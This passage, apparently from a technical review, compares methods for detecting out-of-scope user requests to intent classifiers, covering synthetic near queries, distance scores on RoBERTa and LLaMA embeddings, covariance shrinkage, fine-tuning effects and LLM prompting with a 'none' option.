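Part of the variation comes from the comparison queries. CLINC150's out-of-scope queries are things people might ask a general assistant, and HWU64 is a dataset for a general home assistant. These queries are already hard to distinguish from HWU64's supported requests (AUROC 0.921), so the generated queries have less room to score lower. The same CLINC150 queries differ greatly from banking requests, so the gap on BANKING77 is wide.

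This can't be the whole explanation, because BANKING77 also has the lowest AUROC on the generated queries themselves. Its keywords are probably part of the reason. A question built from frequent banking words is often still related to banking, like the one about foreign exchange officers, whereas a question built from "find" or "locate" can be about any topic. Many of the BANKING77 queries may therefore share both words and a topic with the supported intents.

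The method also picks frequent words, which do not always identify an intent. "Time" and "open" have little to do with flights, and the only words required in one Snips weather query were "like" and "going". ATIS may look easy partly because its generated questions contain so little about air travel. Li, Larson and Leach tried choosing words by their weight in a trained classifier instead, but this gave fewer than five words for 65 of CLINC150's 150 intents.

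*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) offers some evidence, from in-scope queries only, that shared keywords cause classification errors in BANKING77. It used LIME, a method that removes words from a text and measures how the model's prediction changes, to find the most influential words for each intent. Most of an ordinary classifier's errors were confusions between intents whose influential words overlapped. Intents that share keywords usually have similar meanings too, so this doesn't show that the words alone cause the errors.

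The collected queries differ from the generated ones in author, style and vocabulary, and any of these could affect the classifier's confidence. A more controlled test would have ChatGPT write unrelated questions both with and without the required words.

### Shared words and shared meaning

Held-out intents mainly test similarity in meaning rather than shared words. A question about a bill's due date is close in meaning to one about its amount, whatever words it uses. The lost-pet question shares two words with find_phone but is a different request, so a classifier only needs to recognize that it isn't about a phone. Rejecting the due-date question requires a finer distinction within one topic.

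The two tests still give similar scores. With BERT and the same confidence score, Lee and colleagues measured an AUROC of 93.0% on held-out CLINC150 intents and 85.4% on held-out BANKING77 intents, compared with 91.4% and 81.0% on the generated queries. Lee and colleagues trained their classifiers on fewer intents, but a query that shares a couple of frequent words with a supported intent seems about as hard to reject as one from a randomly removed intent. In the masking test, RoBERTa often stayed confident after the shared words were hidden. Together, these results suggest that keywords can mislead a classifier but are not its only source of error.

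Benchmarks that grade out-of-scope queries by distance can miss the first kind, which use familiar words but have a distant meaning. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), which presents a toolkit for building classifiers, uses four grades: held-out intents from the same broad category, held-out intents from other categories, queries from another dataset, and gibberish. This scale has no separate grade for such queries, so the lost-pet question would count as far.

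Queries that are close in meaning to supported intents are harder to generate because their labels are less certain. *How DDAIR you?* (2026) addresses a related problem in generating examples of supported intents. It compares the embeddings of generated utterances with those of known examples to find ambiguous ones, which might belong to a different intent from the one requested. Filtering out-of-scope queries this way would tend to remove those closest to the supported intents, much as ChatGPT's relatedness check does. Someone who knows the supported intents would still have to judge the borderline cases.

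### Training on the generated queries

Developers can also use generated queries as training examples. Older methods often created artificial examples as embeddings rather than text. *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (2021) mixed the embeddings of queries from different intents and found these mixtures much more effective than unrelated text from other sources. Rashwan and colleagues later used the same mixing technique in DROID.

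Li, Larson and Leach added an out-of-scope class to BERT and trained it on collected queries, generated queries, or both. They used 80% of each set for training and 20% for testing, and scored each query by the highest probability given to any supported intent. The first table gives AUROC on generated test queries.

| Dataset | In-scope training only | With collected queries | With generated queries | With both |
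|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.914 | 0.916 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| BANKING77 | 0.810 | 0.874 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| ATIS | 0.953 | 0.974 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Snips | 0.864 | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| HWU64 | 0.917 | 0.927 | 0.985 | 0.986 |

The second gives AUROC on collected test queries.

| Dataset | In-scope training only | With collected queries | With generated queries | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
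| CLINC150 | 0.968 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| BANKING77 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.989 | 0.996 |
| ATIS | 0.964 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Snips | 0.956 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.998 |
| HWU64 | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.924 | 0.961 |

On BANKING77, training on collected examples raised AUROC on the generated queries only from 0.810 to 0.874, while training on generated examples raised it to 0.996. ChatGPT wrote both the generated examples and the test queries, while crowd workers wrote the collected examples, so the classifier may have learned to recognize ChatGPT's questions by their style. The difference in AUROC therefore doesn't establish that near examples teach a classifier something that far ones cannot.

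The test queries may resemble the training queries even more closely than that. ChatGPT wrote four questions for each pair of words, and if Li, Larson and Leach split the queries at random, questions from the same pair ended up in both the training and test sets. About half of the BANKING77 questions passed the checks. If each passed independently, roughly four in five test questions would have at least one counterpart in the training data, written for the same intent with the same two words. Larson and colleagues avoided this in CLINC150 by splitting the out-of-scope queries by prompt. Some of the test sets are also tiny. The one for Snips, a fifth of the generated queries, has 18.

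The second table reports a fairer test, in which classifiers trained on ChatGPT's questions also had to reject queries written by people. AUROC rose on all five datasets, so the classifiers learned more than ChatGPT's style. The gain was 0.025 on BANKING77 and 0.032 on ATIS, but only 0.003 on HWU64, where collected examples added 0.044. That fits IBM's finding that a classifier trained on near examples can still accept most far queries. Li, Larson and Leach recommend training on both near and far queries. The most useful case, in which a classifier trained on generated near queries has to reject near queries from another source, remains untested.

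### Tests on text from other sources

Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on toxic and harmful text in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*. They had Llama 3 write out-of-scope texts, trained a smaller Llama model on them with an extra class for out-of-scope text, and tested it on existing datasets. To generate near texts, they included examples of the familiar data in the prompt. They also trained a second detector on out-of-scope text from the same dataset as the test, to show what the best possible training data would achieve. The last three columns give AUROC in percent on the near test sets.

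| Familiar text | Near test text | Best score without out-of-scope training | Trained on generated text | Trained on the test's own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | SST-2 | 82.3 | 97.7 | 100.0 |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen | 68.7 | 96.6 | 98.7 |
| BeaverTails, unethical behavior | BeaverTails, sexual content, drugs and weapons | 72.0 | 84.6 | 94.5 |
| BeaverTails, unethical behavior | BeaverTails, discrimination and hate speech | 59.0 | 74.4 | 86.4 |

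On far text, such as mathematics and programming problems, the two trained detectors both had AUROCs of about 100%. On near text, detectors trained on generated examples did much better than those with no out-of-scope training, but 2 to 12 points worse than those trained on same-source examples. The largest shortfalls were on BeaverTails, where familiar and unfamiliar texts are different categories of harm from one dataset. Of the comparisons, this is the most similar to held-out intents. If intents behave similarly, an AUROC of 0.996 on queries from the same generator overestimates performance on near queries from real users.

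Training with the extra class also lowered accuracy on the familiar classes, from 83.5% to 68.9% in the third row. Developers can avoid this by leaving the original classifier unchanged and training a second model to reject text. When Abbas and colleagues tried that on Civil Comments with SST-2, accuracy stayed at 92.0% and the detector accepted 8.1% of the unfamiliar texts, slightly fewer than the 10.2% with the combined model.

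*CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 and Mixtral to write user turns that stray from a chatbot's assigned task, such as asking "How do I get my pilot's license?" while booking a flight. A 43-billion-parameter model was trained on GPT-4's off-topic turns and tested on banking, a domain it had not seen in training. It detected GPT-4's off-topic turns with an F1 of 99.3% and Mixtral's with 97.8%, so changing the generator made little difference.

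However, Sreedhar and colleagues found the generated turns simplistic and asked two experts in dialogue systems to write harder ones for 20 banking conversations. The trained models did slightly worse on these but still beat the general-purpose models by a large margin. This offers some support for training on generated examples, though the test covered only 20 conversations from one domain.

In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) used a simpler method and tested it on real user queries. They took supported sentences, deleted the keywords or replaced them with random strings, and labeled the results out of scope. For example, "What is my balance" might become "what is my xqzt". Across six datasets, average out-of-scope recall for a small sentence encoder rose from 37.8% to 48.9%, but the effect varied by dataset. On queries to Curekart, a health shop, recall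 rose from 29.3% to 59.2%. On PowerPlay11, a fantasy sports service, it fell from 79.8% to 66.5%, although the overall F1 score improved. On questions from a shopping forum, it stayed at zero.

These altered sentences keep the sentence pattern and remove the keywords, while ChatGPT's questions do the reverse. Training on them teaches a classifier that "what is my" isn't enough to identify a balance question, but not that "balance" isn't enough either, and may even make it rely more on that word. The classifier could then do better on random user queries and worse on a request for a balance alert.

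## Measurements of embeddings: what distance scores can see

Developers without out-of-scope training examples can still reject requests whose embeddings lie far from those of supported requests. When Podolskiy and colleagues compared encoders and scores on CLINC150, RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance had the best AUROC. How well a distance score handles out-of-scope requests that resemble supported ones depends on where training places the embeddings of those requests, and several groups have measured this.

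### One score, several encoders

Podolskiy and colleagues ran the same comparison on ROSTD and Snips. Snips has seven intents and no out-of-scope queries, so they held out about a quarter of the intents at random to serve as out-of-scope queries. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Encoder and score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | Snips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, maximum softmax probability | 91.5 | 94.2 | 92.4 |
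| Two language models, likelihood ratio | 91.4 | 97.7 | 83.5 |
| Convolutional network, maximum softmax probability | 94.1 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Convolutional network, Mahalanobis distance | 95.2 | 98.1 | 87.1 |
| RoBERTa, maximum softmax probability | 97.1 | 99.3 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance | 98.4 | 99.8 | 97.6 |

The likelihood ratio compares a request's probability under two language models, one trained on in-scope queries and the other on copies of those queries corrupted with random noise.

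Whether Mahalanobis distance does better than softmax confidence depends on the model. It beat confidence on all three datasets only with RoBERTa, and with the convolutional network on Snips it did 6.6 points worse. Its advantage must therefore come from how RoBERTa arranges its embeddings.

### Tight clusters at right angles

Podolskiy and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure that arrangement after fine-tuning on CLINC150's 150 intents. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

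| Measurement on CLINC150 | RoBERTa | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine between the class means of two intents | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Mean cosine between a query and its own class mean | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Length of the class means (standard deviation) | 19.75 (0.23) | 23.07 (1.38) |

RoBERTa's class means are almost exactly at right angles to one another and nearly equal in length. A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, so each intent occupies a narrow cone with a lot of empty space around it. A request whose embedding lies halfway between two class means has a cosine of only 0.71 with each, so a distance score can easily reject it. But if an unsupported request's embedding falls inside one of the cones, a distance score can't distinguish it from requests that belong to that intent.

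The 150 class means span at most 150 of the 768 dimensions, and in-scope queries stay close to those means, so they hardly vary in the remaining directions. Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, which makes it very sensitive to deviations in those directions. A deviation of 0.5 adds 25 to the squared distance in a direction where in-scope queries have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.01 where the standard deviation is 5.

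When Podolskiy and colleagues split the distance into its terms, out-of-scope queries stood out in the terms after the 150th. They saw no such pattern with RoBERTa before fine-tuning, or with the trained convolutional network. Euclidean distance, which does not divide by the variance, did far worse than every version of Mahalanobis distance. A version with a single mean for all in-scope queries did about as well as the usual one with a mean for each intent, and needed less training data.

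Most of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries therefore resemble the far query in the earlier calculation, which was slightly unusual in ten directions. They deviate in many directions that no supported intent uses.

### The queries that land inside a cluster

Most of the detector's errors on correctly labeled queries were of the other kind. Besides the request to read a friend's text message, it also accepted a question about a film star's age, because CLINC150 has an intent for asking the assistant its age.

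Results on Snips depend heavily on which intents are unsupported. At the threshold that caught 95% of out-of-scope queries, the RoBERTa detector rejected an average of 12.3% of in-scope queries, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points over ten runs. Podolskiy and colleagues attribute this variation to the random splits between supported and unsupported intents. Results dropped sharply when a split separated two related intents, such as finding a film screening (supported) and finding a creative work (unsupported). They argue that the other supported intents do too little to make the model learn exactly what the screening intent means.

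They name this as the method's greatest challenge. Their general description, an assistant that supports only one of two related actions, fits the balance alert. They do not report how many of the errors on CLINC150 were of this kind.

### Five examples per intent

Estimating a covariance matrix for 768 dimensions requires a lot of data, but developers of a new assistant may have only a few examples of each intent. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) studied this case at Amazon in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*.

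A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on five examples for each of ROSTD's 12 intents reached an AUROC of 84.98% with Mahalanobis distance when the covariance matrix was computed from those same 60 examples. With the same kind of model but a covariance matrix computed from the embeddings of all 30,000 or so training queries, AUROC rose to 98.92%. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 queries. Full training gives 99.8%, so 60 examples were nearly enough to train the encoder but too few to estimate the covariance well.

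Sixty points in a 768-dimensional embedding space can vary in at most 59 directions. In the other 709 or more, the estimated variance is zero, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives those directions a weight of zero, so a request can lie any distance from the training data along them without changing its score. They include most of the directions in which out-of-scope queries tend to stand out.

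Talur and colleagues fix this by shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix C with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

C_α = (1 − α) C + α v I,

where v is the average variance per dimension and α is 0.1. A direction with an estimated variance of zero now gets a variance of 0.1v. A deviation of √v in that direction, which previously added nothing to the squared distance, adds v / 0.1v, or 10. The paper also tests a version that chooses α from the data and another that keeps only the diagonal of C, and both give similar results.

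The table shows AUROC in percent with five examples per intent.

| Dataset | Examples for the covariance | Usual estimate | Shrinkage | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, merged into 3 intents | 15 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 93.4 |
| Snips, 5 intents | 25 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 85.1 | 94.4 | 93.9 |
| CLINC150, 150 intents | 750 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.0 |

The usual estimate does worst with the fewest examples, as the explanation predicts. With ten examples per intent, CLINC150 provides 1,500 points, and shrinkage no longer helps.

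On ROSTD, shrinkage recovers about two thirds of the gain that the full covariance would have given. Even with shrinkage, distance is not clearly better than the energy score, which needs no covariance matrix. Distance scores 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than energy on three datasets, but results on those datasets varied by about 3 points or more between runs. On CLINC150, energy scores slightly higher. None of these tests separates out the out-of-scope queries that resemble supported ones, although Snips, the only dataset with held-out intents, has the lowest scores.

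### More intents, less room

Talur and colleagues also varied the number of supported intents by training on subsets of CLINC150, keeping the out-of-scope queries the same. Going from 3 intents to 20 cut the distance from an out-of-scope query to the nearest class mean by 20%. With all 150 intents, the average Euclidean distance between in-scope and out-of-scope queries was 37% lower. Detection with the shrinkage estimate got worse as the number of intents grew.

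Part of this is unavoidable, because adding a class mean can shorten the distance to the nearest one but not lengthen it, unless training also moves the embeddings. The change also reflects what the assistant supports. A request to read a text message is far from everything in an assistant with three banking intents, but becomes a near query once the assistant can send texts.

A threshold chosen for an assistant with few intents may therefore fail after developers add more. Suppose the assistant rejects requests more than 10 units from the nearest class mean, and an out-of-scope request lies 11 units away. If new intents cut that distance by 20%, to 8.8, the assistant will accept the request.

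This effect is hard to isolate with the usual covariance estimate because 20 intents also supply more examples than 3. The extra examples improve the estimate, which offsets some of the crowding, and the gap between the usual estimate and shrinkage closes as intents are added.

### Detection without fine-tuning

All of these detectors use an encoder trained to separate the supported intents. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, asked whether that training is necessary. They computed distances using embeddings from pre-trained RoBERTa with no further training, then compared the results with those from three kinds of fine-tuning.

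In tests where the unfamiliar texts came from a different domain, fine-tuning made detection worse. The familiar texts were posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of internet discussions sorted by topic, and the unfamiliar ones came from seven other datasets. Mahalanobis distance on untuned embeddings had an AUROC of 100.0% on six of them and 99.0% on the seventh, IMDB film reviews. After ordinary fine-tuning, the scores ranged from 94.5% to 98.1%. On CLINC150's out-of-scope queries, AUROC fell from 100.0% to 96.4%.

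That last result has little to do with intent detection, because the familiar texts were newsgroup posts, not supported requests. Chen and colleagues report that 20 Newsgroups posts average 289 tokens and CLINC150 out-of-scope queries average 9, so a detector could do very well on this pair by counting words. IMDB reviews, which are much closer to the posts in length, gave the lowest of the seven untuned scores.

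The result also depends on the encoder. In *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*, Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023) used untuned BERT embeddings to distinguish political and entertainment news from IMDB reviews. Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 79.9%. Their own features, which describe the pattern of connections between words inside BERT, reached 94.0%, but performed poorly on news from similar sources and on a held-out class of business news.

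Uppaal and colleagues also split a collection of news articles by class and treated one group of classes as familiar. For the unfamiliar classes in that collection, they found the opposite of their main result.

| Score on held-out news classes | AUROC before fine-tuning (%) | AUROC after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 | 88.7 |
| Distance to the nearest neighbors | 81.6 | 92.4 |

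Changes in the angles between embeddings explain the improvement. Before fine-tuning, two class means were on average 3 degrees apart, while a typical article was 9 degrees from the mean of its own class, so the classes overlapped almost completely. After one pass through the training data, the class means were 89 degrees apart, close to the right angles that Podolskiy and colleagues measured for intents. Held-out articles were 0.1 degrees further from the nearest class mean than familiar ones before fine-tuning, and 12 degrees further afterward.

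This test is easier than it may look because Uppaal and colleagues kept classes with similar meanings together. "Arts" and "Arts & Culture", for example, were both unfamiliar, so a classifier never had to reject one after learning the other, the situation that causes trouble on Snips.

Mahalanobis distance also understates what the untuned embeddings contain. Nearest-neighbor distance, which does not assume Gaussian data, scored 26.6 points higher on the same embeddings. Ren and colleagues likewise gained more than 16 points on untuned CLINC150 embeddings by subtracting the distance to the training data as a whole. An untuned encoder may carry usable information about a new class even when ordinary Mahalanobis distance does little better than guessing.

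### Eight scores on news headlines

In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran et al. (2023) compared a wider range of scores on one model, RoBERTa fine-tuned on seven classes of short news headlines. They tested eight detection scores, including nearest-neighbor distance but not Mahalanobis distance. The table gives AUROC in percent for three of the eight.

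| Unfamiliar text | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines from ten other classes | 74.2 | 77.6 | 80.1 |
| Tweets on similar topics | 74.8 | 84.8 | 92.9 |
| SST-2 sentences from film reviews | 84.2 | 92.6 | 96.4 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.3 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Text in other languages | 95.1 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| Random words from the familiar classes | 59.0 | 60.1 | 67.6 |

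Nearest-neighbor distance was the best of the eight scores on every row. It beat softmax confidence by 18 points on tweets, which differ from headlines in style, but by only 6 on headlines from other classes, where no score exceeded 80.1%. The choice of score matters most when the unfamiliar text differs in more than its class.

For the test in the bottom row, Baran and colleagues built nonsense headlines by drawing random words from the headlines of each familiar class. Even the best score separated these poorly from real headlines. They conclude that RoBERTa still tends to behave like a bag-of-words model, which records the words in a text and ignores their order. This suggests that familiar banking vocabulary can keep the embedding of a request such as the balance alert close to the supported intents. The evidence is indirect because the test used headlines rather than requests, and because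 a person can often guess the topic of such a list of words too.

### Embeddings from larger models

RoBERTa is small by current standards. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested the first generation of Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. Those models are now old, but the test is unusually relevant because the supported and out-of-scope intents came from the same domain. Liu and colleagues kept half of CLINC150's banking intents and treated the other half as out of scope, then did the same for travel.

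They scored requests by cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two embeddings. The results are AUROC in percent.

| Model | Held-out banking intents | Held-out travel intents |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, no fine-tuning | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| LLaMA-13B, no fine-tuning | 90.3 | 92.2 |
| LLaMA-30B, no fine-tuning | 91.0 | 92.8 |
| LLaMA-65B, no fine-tuning | 95.6 | 97.6 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 96.4 | 97.8 |

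On text from other datasets, all four model sizes scored at least 99.0% without fine-tuning. Size mattered only for held-out intents, where fine-tuning the smallest model helped slightly more than using one nine times as large. At the threshold that accepted 95% of in-scope banking queries, the untuned 65-billion-parameter model still accepted 20.0% of the out-of-scope ones, and the fine-tuned smallest model accepted 14.7%.

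Cosine distance also avoids the covariance problem. With one training example per intent, each example is its own class mean, so every deviation is zero and the covariance matrix is all zeros. Mahalanobis distance then had an AUROC of exactly 50%, while cosine distance reached 90.5% on banking. With five examples per intent, Mahalanobis distance reached 86.3% and cosine distance 96.2%.

A large version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the same banking intents, scored 82.1% with Mahalanobis distance and 79.3% with cosine distance. When the supported intent was asking for a bank balance, RoBERTa accepted most queries from the "bill_balance" intent, such as "what are my bills this month". LLaMA rejected most of these, though it accepted "what is the balance on my bills", which shares the word "balance" with the supported intent.

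Liu and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's errors to the shape of its embedding space. Pairs of CLINC150 queries have an average cosine similarity of 0.999 in RoBERTa and 0.47 in LLaMA-7B, so RoBERTa's embeddings lie in a narrow cone. This explanation is doubtful for errors after fine-tuning, because Liu and colleagues describe the cone in the models as released, and Podolskiy and colleagues found that fine-tuning spreads RoBERTa's intents out to right angles. Mahalanobis distance would also remove most of the effect, because it subtracts the class mean and rescales every direction. LLaMA's much larger size and broader pretraining seem a likelier reason for its better results.

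A later paper, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025), studies systems that answer questions from a document collection and should decline questions from another domain. Its method selects a few informative directions in the embedding space, and on some datasets this was about as accurate as nearest-neighbor distance in all 768 dimensions. A few directions may therefore be enough to recognize a question from another domain. But a request that resembles a supported one can differ in a direction that the in-domain data give no reason to select, as with the balance alert and notifications.

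*AP-OOD* (2026) addresses a loss of information before any distance is computed. Many detectors average the embeddings of all the tokens in a text. If one text has two tokens at +2 and −2 and another has two tokens at 0, both average to 0, so any distance computed from the average is the same for both. The paper replaces the plain average with attention pooling, which can give some tokens more weight than others. Averaging could also hide what makes a near query different. If only "warn" is unusual in "Warn me when my balance is low", averaging over the seven words shrinks its deviation to a seventh.

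*Trust The Typical* (2026) uses embeddings of ordinary, harmless requests to detect unsafe prompts. The distances of 10,000 such embeddings from their mean closely follow the distribution for a Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions. This makes the earlier dilution calculation, in which hundreds of ordinary directions hid a shift in one, seem more realistic.

### What fine-tuning throws away

According to *Trust The Typical*, models need fine-tuning for their task, but fine-tuning degrades the geometry that detection relies on. For near queries, the worry is that an encoder trained on three banking intents may lose whatever distinguishes an alert from a question. The published comparisons support the paper's claim for far text but mostly contradict it for new classes. All figures below are AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance, in percent.

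| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE sentence pairs | 100.0 | 94.5 | Uppaal and colleagues |
| IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | 99.6 | 89.3 | Uppaal and colleagues |
| SST-2 reviews | IMDB reviews | 100.0 | 69.9 | Chen and colleagues |
| Tweets | Wikipedia comments | 90.6 | 65.8 | Chen and colleagues |
| News, some classes | News, other classes | 55.0 | 88.7 | Uppaal and colleagues |
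| AG News, 4 classes | AG News, other classes | 61.5 | 73.5 | Chen and colleagues |
| CLINC150 intents | CLINC150 out-of-scope queries | 82.7 | 97.6 | Chen and colleagues |
| Half of the banking intents | The other half | 89.6 | 95.8 | Liu and colleagues |

Fine-tuning lowered the score in every row where the unfamiliar text came from another source and raised it in every row where the text came from the same source. Only the last row tests held-out intents from one domain, and it uses LLaMA-7B, while the other rows use RoBERTa. CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries include both near and far examples.

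If fine-tuning had destroyed information about new classes, restoring the earlier features should help detect them. Chen and colleagues tried this in two ways. They protected the pretrained features by training the final layer first and then the whole model, and they averaged the distance scores from the untuned and fine-tuned models after putting both on the same scale. The table gives the share of unfamiliar texts that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

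| Embeddings | Background shift (%) | Semantic shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| After fine-tuning, final layer first | 60.3 | 41.6 |
| Untuned and fine-tuned scores averaged | 36.9 | 36.1 |

Both methods made the detector much better at detecting changes of style or source but slightly worse at detecting new classes. On CLINC150 alone, averaging the two scores raised the share of out-of-scope queries accepted from 12.3% to 14.9%.

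*Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, recovered lost features from the fine-tuned model itself. Detectors usually use the embedding of a single token from the last layer. Averaging the embeddings of all tokens from all layers instead raised AUROC on SST-2 against IMDB from 69.9% to 97.6%, so the information about style was still present in the model. The same change made little difference on CLINC150, where AUROC rose from 97.6% to 97.9%, or on held-out news classes, where it rose from 83.4% to 83.8%.

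Given these results, fine-tuning probably discards little of the information that a distance score could use to detect a typical new class. But averages over many queries can hide a loss that affects a few closely related intents. Fine-tuning may help a classifier reject a hundred requests about unrelated services and still merge the embeddings of questions about a bill's due date with those of questions about its amount. The clearest example is still the image classifier whose embeddings of unfamiliar dogs overlapped with those of cats.

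For text, the evidence is only suggestive. Zhang and colleagues found that RoBERTa became more confident on near queries when they trained it on all the available examples. In the held-out news test, the AUROC of nearest-neighbor distance peaked at 93.4% after three passes through the training data and fell to 92.4% after ten, while accuracy on the familiar classes rose from 84.2% to 89.0%. Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping fine-tuning early to preserve detection, but they base that advice mainly on their far tests. A one-point drop in a single run of the news test is weak support for it, and Mahalanobis distance improved from 86.7% to 88.7% over the same period.

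A direct test would take pairs of intents such as "bill_due" and "bill_balance", fine-tune on only one intent from each pair, and measure how well the embeddings separate the two before and after. Liu and colleagues came closest with their banking intents, but they examined individual errors only in the fine-tuned models, so it is unknown whether the untuned LLaMA would have distinguished a bill's balance from a bank balance.

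## Large language models asked to reject requests

A large language model can classify requests without any training on the supported intents. Developers list the intents in the prompt and tell the model to answer "none" if a request fits none of them. For the three-intent banking assistant, the prompt might read:

```
Choose the intent that matches the customer's request.
check_balance: requests about the account balance
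report_lost_card: reports of a lost or stolen card
pay_bill: requests to pay a bill
If none of these matches, answer "none".
Request: warn me when my balance is low
```

A fine-tuned classifier infers the boundary of an intent from examples. With a large language model, developers describe the boundary in the prompt, optionally adding examples, and can change it by editing the prompt without retraining the model. Rodrigues and Vas split CLINC150's intents between two imaginary apps, 75 each. RoBERTa, trained on one app's intents, classified 96.8% of that app's queries correctly and none of the other's, because it had no outputs for the other app's intents. Claude Haiku 4.5, which saw only the names of the relevant app's intents, classified about 94% of queries correctly for both apps.

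### Descriptions that leave the answer open

The prompt above does not specify whether balance alerts are in scope. A request for an alert is about the account balance, so "check_balance" is a reasonable answer, even if the developers only meant showing the balance. A model can't tell from this description which they meant, however well it understands English. The description "The customer wants to see the current balance" would exclude the alert. It would still be unclear whether "can I afford a £40 bill" is in scope, since the customer needs the balance but asks for a judgment.

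*Agentic Clustering* reports errors from both loose and narrow readings. Its classifier, GPT-5-mini, rejected 891 of CLINC150's 1,000 out-of-scope queries and 96 of the 4,500 in-scope ones. It accepted a question about a credit card's cashback rate under a category for asking how much cashback the customer has. It rejected "how can i unfreeze my bank account", which CLINC150 counts as a supported request. In that case the model correctly applied the category's description, which was too narrow because it covered only asking why an account is blocked.

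The out-of-scope option also had a description, which reserved it for texts outside the categories and "not just a poor fit". Under that wording, a text that fits a category poorly still belongs in that category. This may explain why GPT-5-mini put a request to restart a newspaper delivery under a category for placing orders, even though it described that category as only the closest fit.

These results are not directly comparable with those of classifiers trained on CLINC150's 150 intents, because AI agents created the categories by reading samples of the unlabeled test queries, grouping them and writing descriptions. In another run, the agents also created categories for general knowledge and household advice, and GPT-5-mini then placed 711 of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries in supported categories. Out-of-scope recall was 28.9% instead of 89.1%, with the same model and queries. Many of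 these placements were reasonable, because a trivia question is in scope when the list has a category for trivia.

### Longer lists and broader intents

Early tests gave much worse results. In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) the names of some intents and tested it on queries from the others. When it was given 75% of BANKING77's intents, ChatGPT rejected 15.6% of the out-of-scope queries, while UniNL, a fine-tuned detector based on nearest neighbors, rejected 85.7%.

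They then varied the number of supported intents and kept the number of out-of-scope intents at 20. The table gives out-of-scope recall in percent.

| Supported intents | ChatGPT, names only | ChatGPT, five examples per intent | UniNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6 | 88.9 | 90.9 |
| 10 | 51.7 | 79.5 | 89.1 |
| 20 | 48.5 | 65.8 | 87.9 |
| 30 | 30.6 | 47.6 | 78.1 |
| 40 | 31.9 | 32.8 | 77.3 |

A longer list is also more likely to contain a close match for an out-of-scope query. If each banking intent has one close match, as assumed earlier, the chance that the list includes it rises from 7% with five intents to 53% with 40. But with the same increase in intents, UniNL lost 14 points, while ChatGPT given only the intent names lost 41, so the length of the list itself probably caused some of ChatGPT's drop.

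With 40 intents, adding examples raised ChatGPT's in-scope accuracy from 67.3% to 86.8% but barely changed its out-of-scope recall. The examples evidently helped it distinguish supported intents from one another but did little to help it recognize unsupported requests.

ChatGPT sometimes answered with a label that was not on the list of intents in its prompt. Asked how many prime numbers there are between 0 and 100, for example, it answered "math". With all 150 CLINC150 intents in the prompt, it gave an unlisted label for about 8.5% of test queries. Wang and colleagues count these answers as failures, but software that treated any unlisted label as a rejection would have handled the prime-number question correctly.

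In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora and colleagues varied both the number and breadth of intents. They wrote queries for 20 narrow shopping intents, such as asking for laptops under a certain price or asking whether a particular laptop costs less than that. They randomly merged up to five related intents into a broader one, then gave each model one to five of the resulting intents. As the intents became broader and more numerous, language models got worse at detecting out-of-scope queries, and their performance fell more than that of a small fine-tuned encoder. Breadth hardly affected the language models' in-scope accuracy, so it mainly made them accept queries they should have rejected.

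Random merging can put price and delivery time into one intent while leaving out customer reviews. Such an intent has no natural description, and a broad intent with a clearer boundary might cause less trouble. The comparison with the encoder is also uneven, because the encoder's AUROC covers every possible threshold, while a model that outputs only a label has a single operating point. That model's AUROC is the average of its out-of-scope recall and the share of in-scope queries it accepts.

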